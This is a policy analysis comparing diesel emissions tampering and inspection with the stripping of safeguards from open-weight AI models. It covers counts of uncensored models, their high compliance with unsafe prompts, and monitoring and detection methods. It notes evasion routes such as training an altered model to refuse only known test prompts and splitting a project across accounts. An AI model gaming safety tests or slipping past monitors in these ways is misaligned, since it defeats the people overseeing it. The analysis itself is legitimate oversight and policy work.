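The agency's internal watchdog, the EPA Office of Inspector General, was more careful. In *Report Overview with Seth Gerhart*, a podcast about the office's review of the enforcement program, its analyst Seth Gerhart said "No one really knows" how widespread tampering is. He added that the rate could be as high as 40 percent of all diesel trucks after allowing for other kinds of truck, partial tampering and sellers EPA had not yet found. That number came from a member of EPA's enforcement staff, and Gerhart gave no calculation for it, so it is best read as an insider's guess at the upper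 end.

The same podcast includes a claim that the tampered 15 percent produce about 75 percent of the emissions from all diesel trucks. This figure may come from EPA's tables. EPA calculated that the deleted pickups will emit as much NOx as 9.7 million factory-condition ones. The count leaves roughly 3.2 million pickups untampered, so the deleted ones would emit 75 percent of the combined NOx. If that is the source, the claim holds only for NOx from newer heavy pickups.

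Gerhart's office also asked whether enforcement had shrunk the market, and EPA could not show that it had. A senior official cited a drop in defeat devices appearing in search engines, but that could equally mean sellers had become more discreet. Gerhart's office suggested that EPA track reductions in the half-million figure. But that figure is a total for a decade of sales, so even if sales stopped, it would fall only slowly, as old trucks were scrapped or repaired. The number of new deletes each year would be a better measure.

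Any new count would again need sales records, and access to them depends on enforcement. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its suit against EZ Lynk. According to Pickup Truck Talk's *DOJ Drops EZ Lynk Diesel Tuner Lawsuit After 5-Year Legal Fight* (2026), that also ended the government's attempt to get personal information on potentially hundreds of thousands of the company's customers. Truck owners had privacy reasons to welcome this, but the records might have shown how many trucks had been tuned and when.

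Without a measured tampering rate, projections vary widely. In August 2026 eight environmental groups objected to EPA's proposal to end derates on new highway engines. In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties* (2026), they had to assume what share of heavy vehicles would then run without exhaust fluid, and they tried 2, 10 and 20 percent. The projected additional NOx by mid-century ranges from 2.4 million to 42 million tons, and most of that spread comes from the assumed percentage.

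### The market in units and dollars

Court cases offer a rough check on the count and some idea of how much buyers spent. The Drive's *Feds Nail Another Diesel Shop* reports that one dealer, Rudy's, sold nearly 44,000 imitation tuners for about $33 million, or about $750 each. At that price, tuners would have cost $264 million for EPA's confirmed trucks and $418 million for the scaled-up total. That averages $24 million to $38 million a year from 2009 to 2019, not counting pipes, recirculation parts or labor.

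The full market was probably much larger than this. Federal prosecutors alleged that a single group of online businesses took in more than $74 million from defeat devices between 2017 and 2023, over $10 million a year, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Four Business Owners Indicted for Smuggling* (2024). That figure may never be tested in court, because in January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop pending criminal cases over defeat devices, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Department Of Justice Halts Federal Diesel 'Delete' Prosecutions* (2026).

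The count also looks plausible next to one large tuner's account of its own business. The head of the Louisiana company in EPA's 2022 news release said that it had tuned over 175,000 vehicles and was tuning more than 500 a week. That weekly rate is about 26,000 a year, or about half the average of some 51,000 deleted pickups a year in EPA's scaled-up total. Not all of the company's tunes were deletes, and it may have exaggerated to attract customers. But if even half of those 26,000 tunes were deletes, a national total in the hundreds of thousands is not surprising.

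Counts of devices are much higher than counts of trucks, because one delete can require several products. In the years before the 2020 report, EPA settled more than 70 civil cases covering over a million defeat devices for all kinds of vehicles. According to EPA, one parts company sold 39,792 of them in under two years, and about 36,000 were kits for disabling exhaust recirculation. An owner who fitted such a kit would normally have needed a tune as well, perhaps from another seller.

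### Counting uncensored models

Researchers who want to know how many people strip safeguards from AI models have no sales records to check, so they count what is on public websites. The most detailed attempt is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026). The company searched Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open-weight models, for 55 telltale terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones. It also went through everything that 15 prolific makers of uncensored models had posted there. The search found 17,727 repositories, the folders in which people publish models. The company used the language model GPT-5 to sort them, and it rejected 30 percent as irrelevant.

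That left 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original. Most of the rest were blends of several models. Compression shrinks a model so that it fits on an ordinary computer, usually with some loss of quality. The people who alter models are mostly not the ones who repackage them. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61 percent of those published only one, while three redistributors made 52 percent of the copies. One of the three repackages models of every kind, and only 6 percent of its output is uncensored models.

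Production jumped in November 2025, after a programmer released a free tool that automated the work. The average rose from about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month afterwards. The tool accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026, or about 180 a month. People apparently made the remaining 155 or so a month in other ways. That is still well above the old rate, so the tool caused only part of the increase. The split is uncertain because more than a third of all originals carry too little information to identify the tool used. A keyword search may also find models more easily when their makers name a well-known tool.

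10a Labs searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use these models. Its classifier labeled 411 of them, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or otherwise exploiting the missing safeguards. The other 75 percent could serve good or bad purposes. General chatbots were the largest category, at 37 percent. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and the rise began months before the tool came out. 10a Labs links it instead to Ollama, a program that makes it easy to run models at home. If that is right, the number of people using uncensored models may depend more on convenience than on how many such models exist.

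This count covers only Hugging Face and public code on GitHub, so it leaves out Chinese sites such as ModelScope, private collections and files that people pass on directly. GitHub also returns at most 1,000 results per search, which cut short some of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean searches. More seriously, no person checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, so nobody knows how many entries are wrong or how many models it overlooked. The 25 percent figure for malicious applications has the same weakness. It also depends on where the classifier drew the line between malicious and legitimate, because a penetration-testing program for security professionals can look much like one made for criminals.

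Other counts differ widely, mainly because they define the subject differently. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories by searching for keywords, including "roleplay", which many people use for models with nothing removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 models by starting from about 1,200 known examples and using the descriptions posted with each model to trace which were built from which others. This is a good way to find uncensored models that can't be identified by name, and all 84 models sampled were uncensored. A simpler measure is the number of models that Hugging Face lists under the name of one popular removal method. That number was over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story.

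| Count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Repositories of models that someone deliberately uncensored, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories with terms such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models without effective safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| WYSU | Models listed under the name of one removal method | Over 6,000 |

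The count by Lin and colleagues includes models that no one has tampered with. Its most downloaded entry, with about 20 million downloads, is a model that the French company Mistral released without moderation. EPA left trucks built before 2003 out of its tampering rate because they had no filters to remove. An estimate of AI tampering would likewise have to leave out models released without safeguards, although these may be just as useful to criminals as tampered models.

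Compressed copies make up most of the models in two of the studies, despite their different methods. They are about 75 percent of the models that Lin and colleagues found and 70 percent of the originals and copies that 10a Labs found.

### Why repositories and downloads are not users

EPA could estimate a tampering rate from sales because it had sales records, tunes that were each locked to one truck, and a register of trucks. Uncensored AI models are usually free and work on any computer, so they have no equivalent sales records or locks. Nobody registers the home computers that run AI models either, so there is no total from which to calculate a percentage. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer observe or trace how people use it.

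Sokhansanj explains why download counts are a poor substitute for sales figures. Hugging Face counts downloads per repository but publishes nothing about who made them, and some repositories hide their counts. The counts can overstate the number of users, since a person who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time, and one who changes laptops will download it twice. They can understate it by even more, because the operator of a website can download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. One paid service that Lin and colleagues describe reportedly had over 14,000 active users.

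Averages are also misleading here. The models Lin and colleagues found averaged 15,461 downloads each, but only about 8 percent had more than 10,000. The ten most popular account for nearly half of the downloads, and several of those are ordinary releases like Mistral's. In Sokhansanj's data, the top 5 percent of providers had over 60 percent of the downloads. A repository count therefore mixes a few widely used models with thousands that perhaps hardly anyone has opened.

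Repository counts are still useful for tracking trends if the counting method stays the same. A fourfold rise in monthly output is too large to come from classification errors. It shows that uncensored models have become easier to make, though the number of people who want one may not have quadrupled.

A company that sells access to an uncensored model is the closest equivalent to a tune maker, because it has customer accounts and payments. 10a Labs describes one such company, Venice.ai, which commissioned an uncensored model and charges people to use it. A regulator with a legal reason to ask could count such a company's customers, but the count would include only users of the hosted service, not people who run the same model at home.

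### Evidence of harm from altered models

Suppose that someone tried to write EPA's formula for uncensored models. It might run like this:

added harm = copies in use × dangerous requests per copy × (share answered when altered − share answered when not) × chance that an answer leads to harm

So far researchers have measured only how much more often altered models answer requests. Sokhansanj gave altered and unaltered models unsafe prompts on topics such as fraud and election disinformation. The 20 altered models complied 80.0 percent of the time, compared with 19.2 percent for the unaltered ones. Lin and colleagues used a different set of prompts and found rates of 69 and 23 percent. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, which would include nonsense, so they also had two other language models grade how harmful the replies were on a scale of one to five. Altered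 models averaged above four and unaltered models below two.

A high score does not mean the answers would work, since a confident recipe with the wrong temperature would probably still score as harmful. The model's capability also matters, and none of the repository counts adjusts for it, whereas EPA sorted trucks by the equipment removed from them. About 41 percent of the entries in the 10a Labs data are small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on an ordinary laptop and are far weaker than the best systems.

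Evidence on the other factors is mostly anecdotal. According to WYSU, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to work out the type and amount of explosives needed to destroy a building in the United States. A user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended the tool that automates the work. Some people on X said they made pornography with altered models. All of these accounts are self-reported, and none shows that an attack or fraud followed.

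Commercial and criminal services give somewhat firmer evidence. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites and 229 open-source applications running on models without safeguards, and 32 listings about such models on three underground forums. Most of the websites offered erotic role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers established what these services advertised and which models they ran on, but did not count victims. They also mention WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. It reportedly ran on a freely available early release of a model, which they include in their list of "uncensored" models. Even a perfect ban on tampering would not stop criminals who can use a model like that.

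Only harm that would not have happened otherwise counts in judging such a ban. WYSU points out that people have also used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence. A would-be bomber might have used a jailbroken chatbot, an unmoderated older model or a search engine instead. The chief executive of an AI security company also told WYSU that models without safeguards are useful for cybersecurity research and catching criminals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. If so, the total number of copies hardly matters, because a few dozen determined people could do most of the damage.

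For diesel trucks, analysts can use a tampering rate to estimate deaths. NRDC and the groups that wrote to EPA with it assumed that 2 percent of heavy vehicles would run without exhaust fluid, and projected between 16,200 and 37,300 premature deaths. The 2 percent is a guess, but decades of medical research link the pollution to the deaths. No comparable research links an AI model's answers to injuries.

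The most useful data would come from investigations of real crimes. When police search a suspect's computer, they could record which model was on it, whether someone had altered it, what the suspect asked and whether the answers played any part in the crime. Keeping the same records for suspects who used hosted chatbots would allow a comparison. Like EPA's sales records, these would cover only the cases investigators had found, so they would give a minimum count rather than a rate. They would also miss people who were deterred by a refusal, since there would be no crime to investigate. Even so, a few hundred such records would be better evidence of whether tampering matters than another count of repositories.

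## Detecting tampering in use

EPA's sales records show roughly how many pickups owners have deleted, but not which ones. An inspector can identify a deleted truck by looking underneath it, reading data from its computer or measuring its exhaust. An investigator can also ask a seller to identify the people who bought the parts. All of these methods miss some deleted trucks, often for reasons that would also apply to AI products.

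### Looking under the truck and reading its fault codes

The oldest check is a visual one, in which an inspector compares the parts on the vehicle with those it had when new and fails the vehicle if a catalyst or filter is missing. A straight pipe is obvious from under the truck, but an empty filter casing and a recirculation valve that software has shut both look normal from outside.

California's compulsory emissions test, Smog Check, includes a visual inspection, but most failures come from on-board diagnostics. Stations carried out about 10.5 million first tests on vehicles with modern diagnostics in 2025, according to the California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Executive Summary Report*. About 1.3 percent failed the visual check and 6.8 percent failed on diagnostics. Nearly all of these vehicles run on gasoline. Most failures are probably due to wear, and a worn-out catalyst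 can set the same code as a sabotaged one.

For the diagnostic test, the inspector plugs a reader into a port under the dashboard. The engine computer reports whether the warning light is on, which fault codes it has stored and whether it has finished its self-tests, which engineers call readiness monitors. The self-tests are there partly to catch drivers who clear the fault codes just before the inspection. Clearing the codes also erases the self-test results, so the computer isn't ready and California fails the car.

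Codes that someone cleared a few weeks before a test are harder to interpret. The Oregon Department of Environmental Quality tracks how many vehicles pass within a month of having their codes cleared, and treats these passes as a sign that the coming test prompted a repair. Some of those drivers may have cleared the codes only to turn off the warning light.

A delete tune defeats the diagnostic test because it reprograms the computer that reports faults. EPA tested a Ford F-350 with no filter or catalysts, using three delete tunes. When investigators scanned the truck immediately after loading each tune, they found no fault codes and the warning light was off.

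A stricter readiness rule can catch some of these trucks. Until July 2023, California passed diesels of model year 2007 or newer with up to two unfinished self-tests. It now excuses only the tests of the particulate filter and of one catalyst, as the California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *BAR Implements Updated Diesel Smog Check Standards* explains. Before adopting the rule, the Bureau checked that most diesels could meet it after 15 restarts and 200 miles. Some trucks with illegal software that had passed under the old rule failed under the new one, presumably because their tunes prevented some self-tests from ever finishing. The new rule still excuses the self-test for the filter, one of the main parts a delete removes.

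Inspectors can cheat too. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026) describes "clean plugging", in which a technician connects the reader to a car that is sure to pass, or to a simulator that produces passing data. The state responds by sending in undercover cars with planted defects and scoring stations on how the vehicles they certified do at their next inspection. In 2024 the bureau recommended automatically locking a station's test equipment when its software detects signs of fraud.

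### Comparing the engine software with the original

An inspector can also check the software directly. The manufacturer gives each engine program a name, the calibration identifier. The computer calculates a checksum, the calibration verification number, from the program's contents, and this number changes whenever someone alters the program. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Cal ID and CVN Detect Programming Modifications* notes that the identifier and checksum together uniquely identify the software.

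An inspector needs to check both the name and the checksum. When Eastern Research Group tested three tuners on the Ford, all of them changed the checksum, but one left the factory name in place. An inspector who compared only names would have passed that truck.

California has collected these numbers during inspections since 2015, according to *California Smog Inspectors to Check for Illegally Tuned Vehicles* in SEMA News, which is published by the parts industry's trade association. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair acknowledges in *Illegal Software Modifications Detected During Smog Check Inspections* that software changes were difficult or impossible to detect before the state began using the numbers. Since 19 July 2021, a mismatch has been enough to fail a vehicle.

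*BAR-OIS Modified Software Implementation* (Hedglin, 2021), a presentation by a Bureau engineer, describes the procedure. The system compares each vehicle's data with data from similar vehicles. It accepts the manufacturer's software and any version approved by the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator. Vehicles with any other software fail, and their owners must have approved software restored before a retest. Owners who say their software is original can go to a state referee, who requires a dealer to confirm in writing that the software's name and checksum are correct for that specific vehicle.

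Hedglin expected the check to fail five to ten vehicles a day across the state. At 2025's volume of about 29,000 tests a day, that is 1.7 to 3.5 in every 10,000. EPA estimated that just under 3 percent of heavy diesel pickups in California have been deleted, a rate about a hundred times higher, but those pickups are a small part of the traffic at a Smog Check station.

The main way around the check is to restore the factory software before the test. When the investigators did this with each of the three tuners, the name and checksum of the Ford's software returned to their certified values, and they found no obvious trace of the change. An owner with a straight pipe would also have to refit the exhaust equipment, because the factory program immediately detects that it is missing. On the Ford, that equipment came off as a single bolt-on section, so refitting it would take some work but not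 a rebuild. One tuner had shut the recirculation valve through software alone, and after the investigators restored the factory program, the scan showed no codes for the valve. A truck with only that change could pass its test and have the tune reinstalled the same day.

The readiness rule makes this more inconvenient. Loading new software normally resets the self-tests, so the owner may have to drive the truck in legal condition for a couple of hundred miles before the appointment.

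Another weakness of the checksum is that the engine computer calculates it, so a tune could in principle make the computer report the factory number whatever the program contains. None of the three tuners did this in 2013, but their makers had little reason to, since California did not start failing vehicles over the number until 2021.

### Measuring the exhaust

An exhaust test does not rely on the truck's computer. In the traditional test for diesels, the inspector revs the engine while an instrument measures the smoke's opacity, or how much light it blocks. That worked on older trucks, but many modern engines make so little visible smoke that they can pass without a filter.

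Several European countries now count particles instead. Belgium introduced the test into its regular inspections in 2022, and the Netherlands and Germany followed in 2023. While the engine idles, an instrument with a probe in the tailpipe counts the solid particles in each cubic centimeter of exhaust. A working filter usually lets through a few thousand at most, while a diesel with no filter often emits several million. The Dutch limit is one million, and the German limit, for diesels that meet the latest European standard, is 250,000. The gap is wide enough that the instrument doesn't have to be very precise. A delete tune cannot hide the missing filter, because the test measures the exhaust itself.

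The test fails cracked filters as well as missing ones. This suits a program meant to reduce soot, but a failure does not show whether anyone tampered with the truck. The test also detects only particles, so a truck with its filter in place but its exhaust fluid system disabled would pass, despite emitting many times its normal NOx. NOx is harder to test in an inspection bay because an idling engine produces little of it and the catalyst needs heat to work. Inspectors would need rollers that put the engine under load, or a way to measure trucks' emissions on the road.

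Remote sensing measures vehicles' exhaust as they drive past. A roadside device shines infrared and ultraviolet beams through the exhaust and measures how much light the gases absorb. The wind dilutes all the gases about equally, so the ratio of NOx to carbon dioxide gives the NOx emitted per gallon of fuel. A camera photographs the license plate. One unit can check thousands of vehicles a day, without scheduled appointments that drivers could prepare for.

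But each reading lasts about half a second, so an untouched truck can give a high reading if its catalyst is cold or it is pulling hard. The factory-condition Ram in EPA's tests was much dirtier in hard driving than in city driving. Many heavy trucks also release their exhaust above the cab, where a beam at car height misses it.

In plume chasing, a car carrying gas analyzers follows a truck, perhaps for a minute, and averages the same ratio. The average is more reliable than a single roadside reading, but a crew can follow only one truck at a time. In European trials, researchers have used the results to choose which trucks the police should stop.

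On-road measurements also provide a check on EPA's estimates. Gary Bishop, who studies vehicle emissions at the University of Denver, said in an article published in The Day that he doubted deleted trucks added as much pollution as EPA calculated. If owners kept deleting trucks over the years, the average emissions of older trucks should rise, and Bishop's data did not show that. But these were local studies, and a study in a place with few deletes would not find much. EPA's estimate for North Dakota is about nine times its estimate for California.

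California uses several of these checks together on trucks over 14,000 pounds, which Smog Check doesn't cover. Its Clean Truck Check replaced an older smoke inspection on 1 October 2024. Trucks with engines of model year 2013 or newer need a diagnostic scan, and older ones need an opacity test and an inspection of their emissions equipment. Roadside monitors also look for trucks with high emissions, and the owner of a flagged truck has 30 days to submit a passing test. This second test protects owners whose trucks gave a misleadingly high reading, but the 30 days also give the owner of a deleted truck time to restore it. A truck new enough for a diagnostic scan might pass with a good delete tune and no restoration, unless the state also compares the software numbers.

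### Surprise inspections

A scheduled test shows a vehicle's condition on a day its owner chose. To learn how people kept their cars the rest of the time, EPA ran tampering surveys from 1978 to 1990. The University of Pennsylvania's library catalogues the series as EPA's *Motor vehicle tampering survey* (1978).

EPA's *Motor Vehicle Tampering Survey-1979* (1980) covered 2,499 vehicles. Inspectors classed 18.0 percent as tampered, meaning that someone had removed or disabled at least one emission control. Another 46.5 percent were "arguably tampered", 2.2 percent were malfunctioning, and a third were in order. The Los Angeles Times' *Smog Control Abuse Cited* (1985) reports a later survey of 4,426 cars and light trucks in 14 cities. Inspectors found obvious tampering in 22 percent and possible tampering in another 29 percent. In addition, 14 percent were built for unleaded gasoline but had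 leaded gasoline, which ruins catalysts, in the tank.

These figures make EPA's estimate of 15 percent for today's heavy diesel pickups less surprising. They do not show that tampering rose between the surveys, because the mix of places and vehicle ages changed. The "arguable" groups are large because trained inspectors often could not tell whether someone had damaged a part on purpose.

EPA also generally found less tampering in places with compulsory inspection than in places without it. Inspection probably accounts for some of the difference. But the places with inspection were mostly cities with bad smog, where drivers and repair shops may have differed in other ways. Drivers who had tampered with their vehicles also had good reason to refuse a survey.

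The nearest modern equivalent is in California. Highway patrol officers direct randomly chosen vehicles to a spot where state staff offer a shortened Smog Check. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair found that about 14 percent of the gasoline vehicles tested in 2024 and 2025 failed, even though each had passed Smog Check within the previous year. The rate was 19 percent in 2018.

The gap between failure rates on scheduled and surprise tests grows with vehicle age. Among eight-year-old vehicles, about 4 percent failed their scheduled test and 5 percent failed at the roadside. Among 25-year-old vehicles, the rates were 15 and 34 percent. Of 125 vehicles that had first failed Smog Check and then passed, 65 percent failed again at the roadside. That figure is very uncertain, since it was 30 percent of 345 vehicles in the previous survey, but both are at least double the overall rate. Fraud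 and temporary repairs are likely reasons for the gap, though the Bureau also lists innocent ones, such as differences in test procedure.

The roadside test is voluntary, and failing it does not change a vehicle's official status, so the survey probably misses many of the worst cases. It also provides almost no information on diesels because the sample was too small to analyze, and in 2024 the Bureau recommended dropping them from roadside testing. Bishop argued in The Day for handling such trucks the way police handle drunk drivers, by stopping and testing them and taking those that fail off the road.

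### Trucks that nobody inspects

According to The Day, 18 states, including Michigan, had no emissions testing program in 2020. Many existing programs cover only gasoline vehicles or exclude vehicles over 8,500 pounds, the weight at which EPA's count of pickups with deleted emissions controls begins.

California is stricter and requires new diesels to take its two-yearly test, although it exempts gasoline cars until they are more than eight model years old. This matters because EPA estimated that about half of all deletes happen by the time a truck is three years old. California does exempt diesels built before 1998 and vehicles registered for off-highway use. Some owners avoid the test by lying on their registration, for example by claiming that they live in a part of the state with clean air or that the vehicle no longer runs on gasoline or diesel.

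EPA estimates that California has the lowest tampering rate in the country and that North Dakota, which has no inspection program, has the highest. This fits the idea that inspection works, but California also pursues sellers itself and has fewer ranches and oil fields per pickup. No one has isolated the effect of inspection from these differences.

Inspection is also expensive. California's stations charged about $60 to $70 per test on average in 2025, so drivers paid roughly $700 million for 11 million first tests. The tests found 960,000 failing vehicles, most of which needed repair whether or not anyone had tampered with them. A program that looked only for tampering would find far fewer vehicles to justify the expense.

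### Following the sales records

Where nobody inspects trucks, a seller's customer list may be the only way to find the owners. In March and April 2026, while suing EZ Lynk over its tuning device, the Justice Department subpoenaed Apple and Google for details of everyone who had downloaded the company's app. It also asked Amazon and Walmart for the names and addresses of the device's buyers. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the requests covered at least 100,000 people. The nearest precedent was a 2019 case in which Apple and Google had to provide information on more than 10,000 users of a gun-scope app.

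The department said it was looking for witnesses who could describe how customers used the product. It argued that people who had accepted EZ Lynk's terms of use no longer had a privacy interest in the information they gave the company. Privacy groups were worried about the number of people involved, and just as worried that the government can demand records in a civil lawsuit without showing probable cause, which a search warrant requires.

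EZ Lynk's lawyers replied that investigating the claim "does not require identifying each person who has used the product" and described the data as being of "low marginal utility", according to Privacy Guides' *DOJ Stopped From Requiring Apple and Google to Hand Over the Data*. Their objection was reasonable. People also use the device to read fault codes and monitor fleets, so a customer list would have mixed owners of deleted trucks with people who used it only for those purposes. The government already had forum and social media posts in which users discussed removing emissions controls, and it could have approached those users first.

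In June 2026 the judge ruled that neither EZ Lynk nor the technology companies had to hand over the users' identities. Brewster (2026), in *Court Halts DOJ Overreach In EZ Lynk Case*, a Forbes newsletter, reports that this protection may not cover users whose names appear in their communications with EZ Lynk. He also reports that the judge noted the two sides would meet over the next two weeks to discuss a narrower request, perhaps for the app's most active users. The government dropped the case in July, so no court decided whether a narrower request was acceptable. Brewster thinks the ruling may set a precedent against mass demands for data. Other judges could find it persuasive, but a trial court's order does not bind them.

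A regulator doesn't always need customers' names. EPA needed only the quantity of each tune sold to estimate the number of deleted trucks, and only the customers' locations to compare states. It could ask a seller for totals by product, year and state, and request identities only for the few customers it had another reason to suspect.

This approach also needs sellers who keep records. The Drive describes Facebook groups where truck owners ask for "weight loss" or "diet plans" when they want a delete, and sellers reply by private message. Some of the sellers are high-school students who got a tune cheaply and resell the file for $150. A subpoena to a large dealer would not reach these sellers.

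Justin Montalbano, who runs the car hacking section of the Def Con security conference, criticized the subpoenas and told reporters that annual checks for defeat devices would be better than collecting customers' personal information. Inspections are better for privacy because each owner reveals the condition of one truck, whereas a customer list can expose people who never tampered with anything.

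### Monitoring accounts on hosted AI services

A company that hosts an AI model is better placed to detect tampering than any vehicle inspector, because every request passes through its computers. Most large providers use smaller models, called classifiers, to check customers' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Staff review some of what the classifiers flag, and the company can warn the customer or close the account. OpenAI and Anthropic have published reports on accounts they closed for fraud, hacking and propaganda.

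Monitoring every request to an AI model is like measuring a truck's emissions on every mile it drives, which emissions enforcement does not do. Monitoring requests detects harmful requests as well as missing safeguards.

Monitoring is weakest when a harmful request looks ordinary, as a poisoner's question about chemistry may. It can also miss a project spread over several accounts, because each account holds only a fragment. Closing an account does little if its owner can open another within minutes. Verifying customers' identities would help, but the company would then hold a passport scan alongside each person's conversations.

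Account monitoring intrudes heavily on privacy even without identity checks. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and software has to scan all of it to find the few dangerous exchanges. Some business customers arrange for the provider to keep no record of their requests, which protects their secrets but also removes evidence investigators would want. A company can reduce the intrusion by deleting unflagged conversations after a fixed period and showing staff only the flagged ones.

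### Checking the software on devices

For products such as camera glasses and cars, the closest equivalent to California's software check is attestation, in which a device proves which software it is running. The manufacturer builds in a chip with a secret key that is hard to extract. As the device starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the original. When a server wants to check the device, it sends a random number, which stops the device from replaying an old answer. The chip signs that number together with the hashes, and the server compares the hashes with its list of approved versions.

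Attestation removes the main weakness of the engine checksum, which comes from the same computer that someone may have altered. Software cannot produce a valid signature for a false report about itself. Many banking apps already use a version of attestation to avoid running on modified phones.

Attestation proves only what software a device is running, so glasses with approved software and black tape over the recording light would pass. The check also works only if the device has to connect to a service that requires it and turns away devices that fail. A manufacturer could make its glasses' AI features depend on passing, because those features usually need the company's servers anyway. It would have less control over a camera that works without a connection.

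Attestation's risk to privacy is moderate and depends on the design. The server has to verify that the device is genuine and unmodified, which it can do without identifying the owner. A careless design would send a permanent serial number every time and let the company track each device. Attestation also flags every unapproved program as suspect, including one an owner installed to fix a fault the manufacturer had ignored.

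### Recognizing an altered model

Someone who has a model file can compare its hash with that of the developer's original. The inspector calculates both hashes, so a tampered file can't supply a false one. But a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering, because compressed copies and models with legitimate further training also have different hashes. California can fail a truck for an unknown checksum because the Air Resources Board keeps a list of approved software, but nobody keeps such a list for AI models.

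A hash is more useful for recognizing files already known to be bad. A hosting site could block exact copies of a particular uncensored model, but recompressing the model would produce a file with a new hash.

A tester can instead send the model unsafe requests and count the answers. In Sokhansanj's study, altered models answered 80 percent of unsafe prompts and unaltered ones 19 percent. A tester could send 20 such prompts and flag any model that answers ten or more. If every model answered at its group's average rate and each answer were independent, this test would miss fewer than one altered model in 1,000 and wrongly flag about two unaltered ones in 1,000.

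Real models vary much more than that. The test would also flag models released without safeguards and models whose refusals weakened by accident in further training, so it shows that a model lacks safeguards but not that someone removed them. The 1979 inspectors likewise found it easier to see that a car's emission control wasn't working than to tell why.

A tester who knows which original a model came from can compare the two models' refusal rates. Researchers have developed fingerprints to identify the original. Developers can train a model to give an odd, secret reply to a particular prompt, and the reply often survives further training. Other fingerprints rely on statistical patterns in the model's weights or answers. A fingerprint doesn't show whether safeguards were removed, so it is useful mainly in combination with a refusal test.

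The maker of an altered model could also train it to pass the test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed millions of diesel cars to turn on their full emissions controls only during testing. Someone who knew the test prompts could similarly train an uncensored model to refuse only those, so testers would have to keep their prompts secret and change them often.

These tests intrude little on privacy when the model is public. A regulator can download it from a hosting site, or open an account on a paid service and send it prompts, much as EPA's contractor bought tuners as an ordinary customer.

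### Models that run offline

None of these checks catches a person who runs an altered model offline on a home computer. There is no account for a company to monitor, and the model runs without approval from a server. The refusal test works only if somebody has the file and knows to test it.

A deleted truck is much easier to detect than an altered model on a home computer. Its owner has to drive it on public roads, past sensors and police, and usually has to renew its registration, which a state can refuse until the truck passes a test. Home computers aren't registered, and running a model on one emits nothing that a sensor outside the house could pick up from the air.

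Investigators could ask hosting sites who had downloaded a particular model, a request similar to the EZ Lynk subpoena. The resulting list would be less useful, though, because it would include researchers, hobbyists and people who never opened the file, and would omit anyone who got a copy from a friend.

The alternative is to search people's computers. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. Security researchers objected that a government could demand the same search for other material, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. A search for altered models would raise the same objection and be harder to justify, because possessing an altered model is generally legal and may harm nobody. It would probably also fail, since people who run open-weight models tend to choose their own operating systems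 and could leave out the scanner.

Investigators can still discover an offline model through what its owner does with the output, such as sending fraudulent messages or posting illegal images. By then they are investigating the fraud or the images, and the model is at most evidence.

### How often a flag is right

Even a good test gives misleading results when tampering is rare. Sensitivity is the share of tampered products that a test flags, and specificity is the share of untampered products that it does not flag. Suppose a test has 90 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity, which would be respectable for a roadside sensor or a classifier.

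If 15 percent of 100,000 products are tampered with, the test flags 13,500 of the 15,000 tampered ones. It also flags 1,700 of the other 85,000, or 2 percent. Of the 15,200 flags, 13,500 are correct, or about 89 percent. The table repeats the calculation for lower rates of tampering.

| Share tampered | Tampered and flagged | Untampered but flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 13,500 | 1,700 | 89 percent |
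| 3 percent | 2,700 | 1,940 | 58 percent |
| 1 percent | 900 | 1,980 | 31 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 90 | 1,998 | 4 percent |

The top row matches EPA's national estimate for newer heavy diesel pickups, and the 3 percent row is close to its estimate for California. Nobody knows the rate for AI products. If a chatbot had 100 million users and one in 1,000 were trying to defeat its safeguards, this test would correctly flag 90,000 people and wrongly flag almost two million.

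A regulator can tolerate some false flags if they are easy to correct. A driver whose truck fails a software check by mistake loses an afternoon and gets a letter from a dealer. Wrongly closing a chatbot account could cut a small business off from a tool it depends on, and a wrongful police search is far worse. A test that is accurate enough for trucks may therefore not be accurate enough for chatbot users.

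Raising specificity helps most when tampering is rare. For half the flags to be right at a tampering rate of 0.1 percent, the test would need a specificity of about 99.91 percent. California's software check must already be more specific than that. At 98 percent specificity it would wrongly fail more than 570 vehicles a day, but Hedglin expected no more than ten failures in total, including correct ones. The check can be this specific because it compares exact numbers with a list of approved ones. Whether a conversation is dangerous is a matter of degree, and no such list exists for conversations.

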